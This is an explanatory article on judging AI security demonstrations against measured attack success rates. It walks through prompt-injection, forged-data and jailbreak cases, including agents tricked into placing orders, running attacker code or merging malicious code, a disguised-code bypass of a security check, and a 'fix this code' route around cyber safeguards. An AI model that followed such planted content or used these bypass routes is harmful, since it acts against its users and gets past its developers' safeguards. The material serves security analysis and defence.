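# Demonstrations of AI security failures and measured failure rates

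## Demonstrations, failure rates and the terms needed to compare them

Security testing of AI systems produces two kinds of evidence. A demonstration shows, live, in a recording or in writing, that a particular attack worked on a particular system at least once. An attack success rate, or failure rate, is the share of attacks in a test that succeeded. Both come from red teaming, in which testers play the adversary and try to make a system do something that its developer or user does not want. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about weaknesses and the attacks that exploit them, but that testers increasingly use it to produce numbers. A demonstration and a failure rate for the same system can seem to conflict when they do not.

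Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and summarise incoming email and send messages. A tester emails the company a message with a line of hidden text instructing the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. In each of 400 runs, the tester resets the assistant to the same starting state and asks it to summarise the inbox. It only writes the summary in 399 runs, and forwards the invoice in one.

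The tester has an unedited screen recording of that one run and a report with the figure 1 in 400, or 0.25%. The recording shows that a stranger can get a company document out of this assistant by sending it an email. The figure is how often that happened with this particular message, assistant and settings. Someone who sees only the recording may conclude, without enough evidence, that the assistant hands over invoices to anyone who asks, and someone who reads only the figure may conclude, also without enough evidence, that it is safe to deploy.

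### The terms

The assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, email or a command line. A chatbot that can only reply to its user is not an agent. The hidden line is a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in content an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate.

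A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. In one unusual example reported by Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers got past a model's defences by rephrasing the forbidden request as a poem. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as different problems because the attacker is different. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, while in a prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

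A safeguard is anything a developer puts in place to prevent either. Refusal training changes the model itself, so that a chatbot declines when someone asks how to build a bomb. An input filter checks what reaches the model, and might remove the tester's email before the assistant reads it. An output filter checks what the model produces, and might hold back a message with an invoice attached. A developer can also limit the assistant's tools. An assistant that cannot write to outside addresses cannot forward the invoice, whatever the model generates. Testers sometimes run a system without some of its safeguards. Kurakin and colleagues ran their main tests of Google's Gemini models without the defences that sit outside the model, so their figures apply to the models and are a poor guide to Google's products built on them. Any result therefore depends on the target system, meaning the model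 under attack together with its settings, tools and safeguards.

An attempt is one run of one attack against the target system, such as one of the tester's 400 runs. A goal is the harmful answer or action that a set of attempts is meant to produce, here forwarding the invoice. Confusing attempts with goals can greatly change a result. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injections in web pages, counts an attack as successful if at least one attempt reaches the goal, and reports success on the first attempt separately. The invented test has a success rate of 100% under the at-least-one rule, since it had one goal and the tester reached it.

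A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, must also decide what counts as success. For the invented assistant, a short script could check the outbox for the invoice. Kurakin and colleagues use a similar program, which compares the agent's action with the one the attacker wanted and accepts only a near-exact match. Judges disagree when success is less clear-cut. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judges to the same 14,560 runs of an agent. They found similar numbers of full successes, 819 (5.6%) and 772 (5.3%), but the first found 298 cases of partial compliance and the second found 1,060. The success rate therefore ranges from 5.3% to 12.6%, depending on the judge and on whether partial compliance counts.

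Finally, a threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. In the invented test, the attacker might be an outsider who wants one invoice, knows the company's email address but nothing about the assistant's settings, and can send a few hundred messages. Published threat models differ a good deal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sends a single text prompt, sees the reply and has no access to the model's internals. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows what the user has asked the agent to do, learns after every attempt whether it worked, and can rework the attack and try again. The paper calls these assumptions deliberately permissive and warns that its numbers do not estimate real-world risk. An outsider who had to guess the user's request and whether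 each attempt had worked would probably succeed less often.

### Possible and frequent

A demonstration supports a claim of existence, which is that the failure happened in at least one run under the conditions shown. One genuine instance is enough, and the 399 uneventful runs do not count against it. If the company had told its customers that the assistant could not send documents to strangers, the recording would have refuted that. But the proof does not extend to other conditions, such as next month's version of the assistant or the same model with fewer tools.

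A rate describes a population, made up of the attacks, goals and settings in the test. Changing any of these may change the rate, even if no one has made a mistake. Very different populations can also give the same rate. Suppose the tester had written 400 different messages and tried each once, and one had worked. The rate would again be 0.25%. That message might work every time, in which case the tester has found a reliable attack and the low rate mostly reflects the 399 messages that failed. Or it might work once in a thousand tries, and the tester was lucky. The tester cannot tell which is true from this test alone and would need to repeat the successful message to find out.

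Averages from real tests can hide the same sort of variation. Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly gave a model 100 harmful requests while varying the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of the individual requests became far more varied.

A tester's count describes only the runs that took place. If one run in 400 succeeded, people usually take this to mean that the assistant fails 0.25% of the time, but that is an inference about runs that nobody has made. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial, where the survival rate among the participants is a fact, but the claim that a treatment is better for patients in general needs further argument. A single genuine success shows that the failure rate under those conditions is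 above zero, though it might be barely above it. A measured rate of zero shows that the failure did not occur during testing, but not that it is impossible.

### Software flaws and model tendencies

In conventional security, people often accept one working exploit as sufficient proof of a flaw and do not ask how often it works. SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites, shows why. A vulnerable website inserts what a visitor types into a form directly into a database command, so a visitor can type something that the database executes. In the worst case, the visitor can read or alter everything in the database. The same input to the same version of the software will normally have the same effect every time, so an engineer can run the exploit to see the flaw, repair the code and run the exploit again to check the repair. Some software exploits, such as those that depend on split-second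 timing, are less reliable, so the contrast with AI systems is partly one of degree.

The repair can also be thorough, because parameterised queries send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, which prevents it from treating the text as a command. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and now rarely affect websites.

A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes what is likely to come next. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the sequence priority, or mark which parts are data, but David C argues that this adds a distinction the underlying technology does not have. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed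 SQL injection, and advises designers to limit the damage a hijacked system can do.

Randomness also affects the output. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely pick early in an answer can change the rest of it. So the invented assistant has a tendency to follow planted instructions, which is weak for this message and perhaps stronger for another, and there may be no faulty line of code for an engineer to find.

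This makes reported failures harder to check. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a 2024 post about paying outside researchers for reports of flaws, says that staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, whether the report was mistaken, or whether the failure happened about once in a hundred tries. If a failure has a 1% chance of occurring in each independent run, an engineer who makes 100 runs still has about a 37% chance of seeing nothing (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If the invented assistant's true rate is 0.25%, an engineer who tries the hidden line ten times will see nothing in more than 97 cases out of 100. Failure to reproduce is therefore weak evidence against a report unless the checker has made a great many runs, though it would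 be strong evidence against an ordinary software exploit. The checker may also be testing a different system from the one in the report, because developers update many influential models without announcing it, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

OpenAI's safety bounty programme (2026) accepts reports of third parties hijacking its agents only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The failure in the invented recording would fall far short of that threshold, even though it is genuine. The rule seems a reasonable way to sort reports, because engineers need failures they can reproduce, but it doesn't determine whether a failure is real.

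A developer can soon block the exact hidden line a tester used without reducing the model's tendency to follow similar ones. Quanta Magazine reports that developers seem to patch jailbreaks as quickly as they appear, and describes a mathematical argument that models protected by filters can never be completely safe. Google explained in 2024 that it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme because a model may have infinitely many of them, it is hard to decide when two are the same, and each typically affects only the session of the user who typed it.

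That last reason does not apply to the stolen invoice, and bounty rules reflect the difference. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that Google's new programme still excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks as content-related issues. However, in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo include theft of sensitive data and rogue actions that result from indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in content the system reads. The reward appears to depend more on the consequence than on the technique. Failures of AI products are also not generally beyond repair. About one in six of the 140-odd reports that Google received in the first year led its product teams to make changes, about the same proportion as in its wider bounty programme.

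### What each kind of evidence can do

Demonstrations reveal failures that no test yet covers. Maple and colleagues take their benchmark's attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and state that they do not devise new ones. Damianakis and Psounis note that a prompt injection benchmark's success rate cannot measure weakness to a technique the benchmark omits. Someone has to find a technique before a benchmark can include it, and a single success is enough to show that it belongs there.

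A demonstration can also show the consequences of a failure. The invented recording shows an email arriving, an assistant reading it and an invoice leaving the company. Tests that measure failure rates often leave out such consequences by design. In the tests of Kurakin and colleagues, the attacker's goal is a random and mostly harmless action, such as getting an agent that is booking a tutoring session to log someone's blood pressure. They wanted to isolate whether the model follows planted instructions, so their tests don't show how much harm a hijacking could do. Rando and colleagues, who sharply criticize loose measurement in this field, still think it valuable to show that people can manipulate models into producing harmful content, even when nobody can quantify the harm precisely.

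Comparing two systems requires failure rates, because a demonstration of each one failing does not establish which is worse. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then disguised by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the disguised ones. Without the plain requests, an observer would have attributed every unsafe answer to the jailbreaks, including many that the models would have given anyway. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, which a collection of successful jailbreaks would not have revealed. The benchmark's developers are unsure why. The models may be robust, they may have failed to make sense of the disguised requests, or the judge may have erred. The developers selected requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a screening round,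 so the 11.08% does not measure how often these models misbehave in general.

A successful demonstration also doesn't show whether later models are harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues ran one automated attacker against successive Gemini models in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. The attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker revised it in response to the model's behaviour. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences can look deceptively strong against fixed attacks. The attacker succeeded in 97 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 69 against 3.7 Flash, 66 against 3.8 Flash and 13 against Gemini 4 Argon. A tester could have filmed a successful hijacking of all four models without revealing this improvement. Argon is not a Flash model, so the last drop may be partly due to the kind of model and not only its date.

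Researchers disagree about how reassuring such an improvement is. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case resistance, meaning resistance to the best attack anyone can find, has barely improved. A falling average failure rate is consistent with that view, and so is a new demonstration against the newest model.

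## Reading a demonstration

Someone watching a demonstration usually wants to know whether the failure could happen to them and whether it can still happen. A two-minute recording rarely contains enough to tell. These questions help, and are easiest to answer in this order.

1. Which product, version and settings did the demonstrator attack? "Claude" or "Gemini" can mean a model, a chatbot, a browser agent or a coding agent, and the settings of a single product matter too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) describes a flaw through which other browser extensions could start tasks in Anthropic's browser agent. Manifold Security, which reported the flaw, rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 if the agent had to ask before acting, and 9.6 if the user had turned that off.
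2. Which safeguards were on? As with failure rates, a result for a bare model may not hold for the product built on it.
3. What did the victim have to click or approve? Some attacks work as soon as the user asks for a summary of an inbox. Others need the user to click an approval box, in which case the wording of the box matters, because people can only refuse what it tells them about.
4. How many attempts failed first? This includes rehearsals and attack texts that the demonstrator threw away.
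5. Did the harmful act happen? An agent can announce that it is sending a file and then fail to send it.
6. Has anyone else repeated it? The best check is a stranger who follows the published method and gets the same result. Confirmation by the developer is also good evidence, since developers have little reason to admit to a flaw that doesn't exist.
7. Has the developer fixed it, and what did the fix change? A fix may close the route that the attack used or only block one attack text. The developer may also deny that anything needs fixing. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic considers the behaviour to be working as designed.

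### Forged data in browser and coding agents

An ordinary prompt injection gives an agent a new instruction. In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues from Seoul National University and two other institutions described attacks that leave the user's instruction unchanged and forge the facts the agent needs to carry it out. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* calls this agent data injection. The attacker writes text that resembles the records an agent's own tools produce, such as the author line of a comment. A conventional program has strict rules about where a record begins and ends, so it would treat the forgery as plain text. A language model has to infer those boundaries and can mistake the forgery for a real record.

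In one demonstration, a user asks a browser agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. A planted review makes the "Buy Now" button look to the model like a "Read More" button, so the agent clicks it to read more and places an order. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser.

The other two main demonstrations targeted the coding agents Claude Code, Codex (from OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (from Google). Both took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems. In one, a user asks the agent to apply a fix suggested by the project's maintainer, and the agent runs a command from a stranger whose comment appears to come from the maintainer. In the other, the user asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. The proposal contains a forged record of the agent fetching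 harmless code, so the agent approves that code but merges the malicious code actually in the proposal.

The paper names the products but gives no version numbers. Its screenshots show only Claude in Chrome and Claude Code. For the other products, readers have only the researchers' statement that the attacks worked.

The victim often had to approve an action. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, and all three coding agents ask by default before running a command. But the approval box in Claude in Chrome showed only that Claude wanted to click on the site, not which button. The one in Claude Code described the attacker's software as a package "suggested by maintainer", because the model had already accepted the forgery. Choi and colleagues conclude that users would probably approve. That seems right for Claude in Chrome, where the box gives even a careful user nothing to object to. It is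 less certain for Claude Code, since a developer might notice an unfamiliar package and check the discussion. The researchers did not test this on users, so the approval rate is unknown.

The harmful acts did happen, although the researchers staged the purchase on a test shopping site. The paper doesn't report how many attempts failed before each demonstration succeeded, but it does describe some of the preparation. An attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data, and for the forged code review the researchers had to use jailbreaks to extract it from the models. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the extraction took varying effort but worked against GPT, Claude and Gemini.

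Choi and colleagues also measured how often forged data deceives models, which makes it possible to set most of the demonstrations beside a rate.

| Demonstration on a product | Nearest measured rate, as a share of attacks |
|---|---|
| A planted review gets a browser agent to click "Buy Now" | 33.3% to 100% on web page data, depending on the model |
| The same attack fails against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives page elements random labels | 0% for all six models when the attacker did not know the random label |
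| A planted comment gets a coding agent to run a command | 31.3% to 43.3% on records such as comments, emails and calendar entries |
| A forged code review gets a coding agent to merge malicious code | None |

The demonstrations and the failure rates paired with them match only loosely. The rates come from tests in which six models from 2025 answered questions about prepared data, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model returned the forged answer, so it didn't have to make the model complete a purchase or get past an approval box. Attacks through web pages succeeded against GPT-5.2 100% of the time, but a browser agent built on GPT-5.2 might not place an order every time.

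The second row is the closest match, because the rate helps explain the demonstration. Atlas resisted the attack because the attacker couldn't predict the label of the "Buy Now" button. When the researchers let the attacker guess such a label correctly, the success rate rose back to 60–100%, so this protection depends on the labels staying secret.

Another test in the paper, closer to real agent use, ran GPT-5.2 as an agent in simulated email, banking, chat and travel tasks. Attacks using forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts, while those using ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935. The second figure alone would make this agent seem almost immune to prompt injection.

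OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid but that his team had not heard of any fix. The researchers published their benchmark, so others can repeat the measurements, but the demonstrations may be harder to repeat if the products have changed.

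### A warning after the code had run

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security firm Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user that the email was malicious. But Manus had apparently started to follow the instruction before a security check stopped it, so the researchers looked for a disguise that the check would miss. After trying several approaches, they found one that worked, an obscure way of writing program code. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it and warned the user only afterwards.

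The "single email" in the headline is accurate for the finished attack but leaves out the emails that failed. Those failures are not very reassuring here, because an attacker can experiment on their own Manus account, where the warnings alert nobody else, and send the victim only the version that works. The number of failures indicates how hard the attack was to develop, but not how reliably the finished email works, and TechRadar reports no rate for that.

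The code that ran was a basic JavaScript statement, which produced the expected output on the server where the agent works. Salt Labs stole no email. The "potentially disastrous consequences" in the headline are therefore an inference about what other code could have done there. The inference is reasonable, because letting a stranger choose what code runs is a serious failure, but the researchers did not show what code running there could have accessed.

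Because the warning came late, a tester who counted every warning as a successful defence would have wrongly recorded this attack as blocked, so the judge has to check whether the code ran.

Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says that the attack no longer works. That probably doesn't mean Manus now resists planted instructions in general. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* had earlier described a different attack, in which a prompt injection could make Manus open part of its machine to the internet without asking anyone. Neither group repeated the other's attack, but the two reports together are better evidence of a general weakness than either is alone.

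### An exploit that needed no model

Developers often run Gemini CLI unattended, for example to review code that strangers have submitted. Novee, a security company, found that in this mode the program trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded any configuration file it found there. An outsider who could put such a file in the folder could make the host computer run commands. Kovacs reports in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that these commands ran before the program started its sandbox, the enclosure meant to contain the agent's actions. The attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by a model. The attacker could have reached any passwords, access tokens and source code available to the automated job.

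Novee (2026) calls the exploit deterministic, meaning that it works every time under the right conditions. One successful run is therefore enough to demonstrate it, as is usually true of SQL injection, and the number of failed attempts hardly matters. There was also no user to approve or refuse anything. The affected versions and settings matter more. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), the flaw affected versions before 0.39.1, and only when the program ran unattended, so someone who typed requests into Gemini CLI themselves was not exposed.

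The same advisory covers another flaw, in which the program ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands when running in a mode that approves actions automatically. An attacker could have exploited this through prompt injection. The advisory lists one severity score for both flaws, the maximum of 10.0, so readers can easily connect the score with the wrong mechanism. Novee's exploit is evidence about the software around the model. It would have worked even if the Gemini model had resisted every prompt injection, so it doesn't belong in a count of successful prompt injections.

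Google closed this route by making the program load such files only from folders that the user has explicitly trusted. Some users may still be exposed. The version that runs on GitHub normally updates itself, but projects that have fixed their version number have to upgrade by hand. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that the flaw had no CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a software vulnerability, so a team that searches only by those numbers could miss it. Novee sells security testing and has a commercial interest in dramatic findings, but that matters little here because Google has published an advisory and a patch.

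### A claim with the method withheld

On 24 July 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most requests in a restricted field, but did not publish it. Withholding a working jailbreak can be reasonable, since publishing it would let anyone use it. But without the method, outsiders cannot try it or check the answers to most of the seven questions.

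A claim to have found a universal jailbreak might be true, and it is more believable from someone with many confirmed jailbreaks than from a stranger. Genuine screenshots of forbidden answers would show that a model gave those answers, but not that the method works on most requests in a field, because the claimant chooses which answers to show.

Independent testers could check such a claim without making the method public. They would write requests that the claimant has not seen, watch the claimant try them on a named version of the model, and publish how many succeeded and how many failed. The claimant could also give the method to the developer privately. Choi and colleagues' attacks are more credible because three companies confirmed them, and a developer's confirmation would do the same for a jailbreak that nobody else had seen.

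Silence from the developer would prove little. It could mean that the claim is false, that the developer fixed the problem quietly, or that the developer couldn't fix it.

### Only the successes appear

People rarely publish a recording of an attack that failed. If an attack works once in 100 tries, someone who makes 300 tries has about a 95% chance of at least one success and can publish a recording of it. That recording looks the same as one of an attack that works four times in five. This is a reason to ask how many tries were made, not to suspect that the recording is fake.

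Even a published rate can be selectively reported. The figure for Claude Code, "up to 80%", is the top of a range. Readers need the rest of the range and the number of runs to know what is typical.

A live demonstration is better evidence if the presenter announces in advance that there will be only one try and the audience would see a failure. An attack that works less than 5% of the time would very likely fail under those conditions, so a success suggests that this attack is not extremely unreliable on this system. This does not hold if the presenter can start again after a failure or switch to a recording.

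Researchers also choose which product to attack in a demonstration. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Zenity, a security company, found more than 20 problems in AI browsers and extensions from five companies. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, its researchers concentrated on Atlas and showed a web page hijacking it into messaging every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. They said Atlas had the strongest protections of the products they tested, so the product featured in a demonstration is not necessarily the weakest. It may get attention because it is well known or because defeating it is impressive.

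Choi and colleagues' report that their attack on Atlas failed is unusual, and it is useful because it points to a defence that works. Failed attacks seldom reach the public, so anyone who uses demonstrations in the news to estimate how often AI systems fail will get a number that is far too high.

### Why a demonstration can understate the risk

Responsible researchers often use a harmless payload, as Salt Labs did, and stop once they have proved their point. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic's browser agent first opened a small alert box containing the number 1, and the demonstration then progressed to an account takeover. Someone who saw only the alert box could easily have dismissed it as a prank.

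A demonstration also usually shows only one route to a harmful result. When Zenity tried to get Atlas to complete a purchase on Amazon, OpenAI's safeguards stopped it. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete the purchase, and the assistant did. A recording of only the first attempt would have made the safeguards look sufficient. An attacker needs only one open route, and researchers with limited time may stop looking after they find one.

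Early disclosure has a similar effect. Salt Labs reported the Manus problem, and the attack stopped working. That is the right outcome, but it means the public record contains the first working version of the attack, not the version a criminal might have developed with another month of work.

Some weaknesses cannot yet be demonstrated. Besides the flaw in Claude for Chrome that Manifold rated, The Hacker News describes a setting that starts the agent with its permission checks off. Only the extension can currently use that setting. If a later bug let an outsider use it, an attack that now stops at an approval box could read a user's email without the user's approval.

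## Judging how serious a demonstrated bypass is

A demonstrated bypass can be genuine and easy to repeat but still matter very little, because how often it works is separate from how much harm it allows. Suppose one jailbreak works every time and gets a chatbot to explain how phishing emails deceive people. This would give an attacker nothing new, since any introductory book on computer security explains the same thing. A jailbreak that works once in 200 tries would be more serious if it got the chatbot to write a working attack on an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success.

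The second jailbreak is more serious because it provides uplift, meaning it gives an attacker something they couldn't get without the bypass. Uplift is measured against a baseline, such as a search engine, a textbook or a weaker model, and the result can depend on which baseline is used. It can also depend on the attacker, since an answer that teaches an expert nothing may help a novice a great deal. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A year later, one of the most capable public models was taken offline because of a dispute about uplift.

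### Claude Fable 5, from launch to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that filter inputs and outputs. Anthropic deliberately set these to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

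Pliny the Liberator, who would claim a universal jailbreak in July, made the first public claim of a bypass within two days. Pliny reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards and obtaining material that could help someone exploit software flaws. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese news article, dates the first coverage to 11 June and adds that there was no confirmed evidence of anyone using Fable 5 in a real cyberattack. Judging how serious the reported bypass was would require comparing the material with what an attacker could get elsewhere, and the article describes no such comparison.

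Security researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the suspension. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, later read their report and described it in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration learned of the problem partly through a phone call between the White House and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

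At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

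### What the two sides claimed

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account the day after the directive. The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". Sacks said that both the partner and the government considered the jailbreak serious, and that he found it hard to see how a jailbreak of something Anthropic had itself promoted as a cyberweapon could be anything else. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also said the company's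 handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass used to find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. Neither this statement nor Anthropic's later account mentions a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, so neither directly answers Sacks's claim that Amodei refused one.

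Moussouris agreed with Anthropic on the technical question. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that the report showed "the model working as intended" for cyber defence. CyberScoop reports that other security and AI experts also saw no evidence that anyone had accessed the dangerous capabilities that worried officials.

Most of these people had a stake in the answer. Anthropic had lost its best public product, and Sacks was defending his own administration's decision. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it had a commercial reason not to exaggerate. Moussouris is the closest to an independent reader. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, but she says it did not pay her. She has also held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity.

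The public had little information with which to check any of these assessments. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no specifics, and the company said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

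Anthropic's first description was also incomplete, because it mentioned only the finding of flaws. In its account of 30 June, the company added that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. That matters because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities its classifiers should block, and listed repairing simple flaws as harmless.

Sacks infers how serious the bypass was from what the model can do, but even a very capable model can have a minor bypass. The Amazon researchers had Fable 5 work on known and planted flaws, which is far from demonstrating a cyberweapon. Still, the worry behind his argument is reasonable. If changing a few words gets past one safeguard, officials have some reason to doubt the others, and they may not want to wait for a worse demonstration. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi holds both that there was no jailbreak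 and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. These positions are compatible because a company may have good reason to comply with an urgent government request even if the request isn't technically justified.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic tested its claim by giving the tasks in the Amazon report to less capable models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 did. Every model could also write the one exploit demonstration. The company names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model.

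For these tasks, the result is strong evidence that the bypass gives attackers little or no uplift. An attacker who can get the same exploit from Haiku 4.5 gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into writing it. The test is also a better answer to the government than a low success rate would have been, because the dispute wasn't about how often the bypass worked.

The comparison cannot show what the same technique would produce on harder tasks. The flaws were already known or planted, and Anthropic calls them relatively simple. A task that every model can do does not show which model is strongest. To learn whether "fix this code" could unlock the abilities that set Fable 5 apart, testers would have to use it on code with flaws that weaker models miss and see whether Fable 5 finds them. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe a test of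 this kind in its account.

The comparison also has smaller gaps. Anthropic ran it itself, and outsiders could not repeat it without the Amazon report. The company says the other models "could" produce the same results but does not say how many tries they needed. A weaker model that succeeds once in 50 tries is still an alternative for a patient attacker, but a less convenient one.

### The new classifier and its cost

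Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure measures how often one known technique is blocked, and does not show how much harm that technique could have done. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so its endorsement is notable, although it reached the public through Anthropic.

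Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests from legitimate users during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead. The Decoder notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking after the first release.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returned model solved 54.8% of tasks on the first try on the company's own software engineering benchmark, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost roughly half of its lead. Fable 5's results on other professional work hardly changed. Moussouris had predicted something like this, arguing in a passage Willison quotes that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs, because the requests that worked were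 defensive.

The original safeguards had also made Fable 5 much less useful in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI, an evaluation company, in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures lowered that score to 55.56%, but lowered Fable 5's average over the whole test suite only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average can therefore hide a large loss of usefulness for people who work in the fields that the safeguards cover.

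The new classifier made Fable 5 worse at ordinary programming, and the comparison did not settle whether the Amazon technique was dangerous enough to justify that. If the technique gave attackers nothing, blocking it prevented almost no harm, but if it would have worked on harder code, the classifier may have stopped a serious threat that nobody had measured.

### Narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within the safety margin, which was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, which would include Pliny's.

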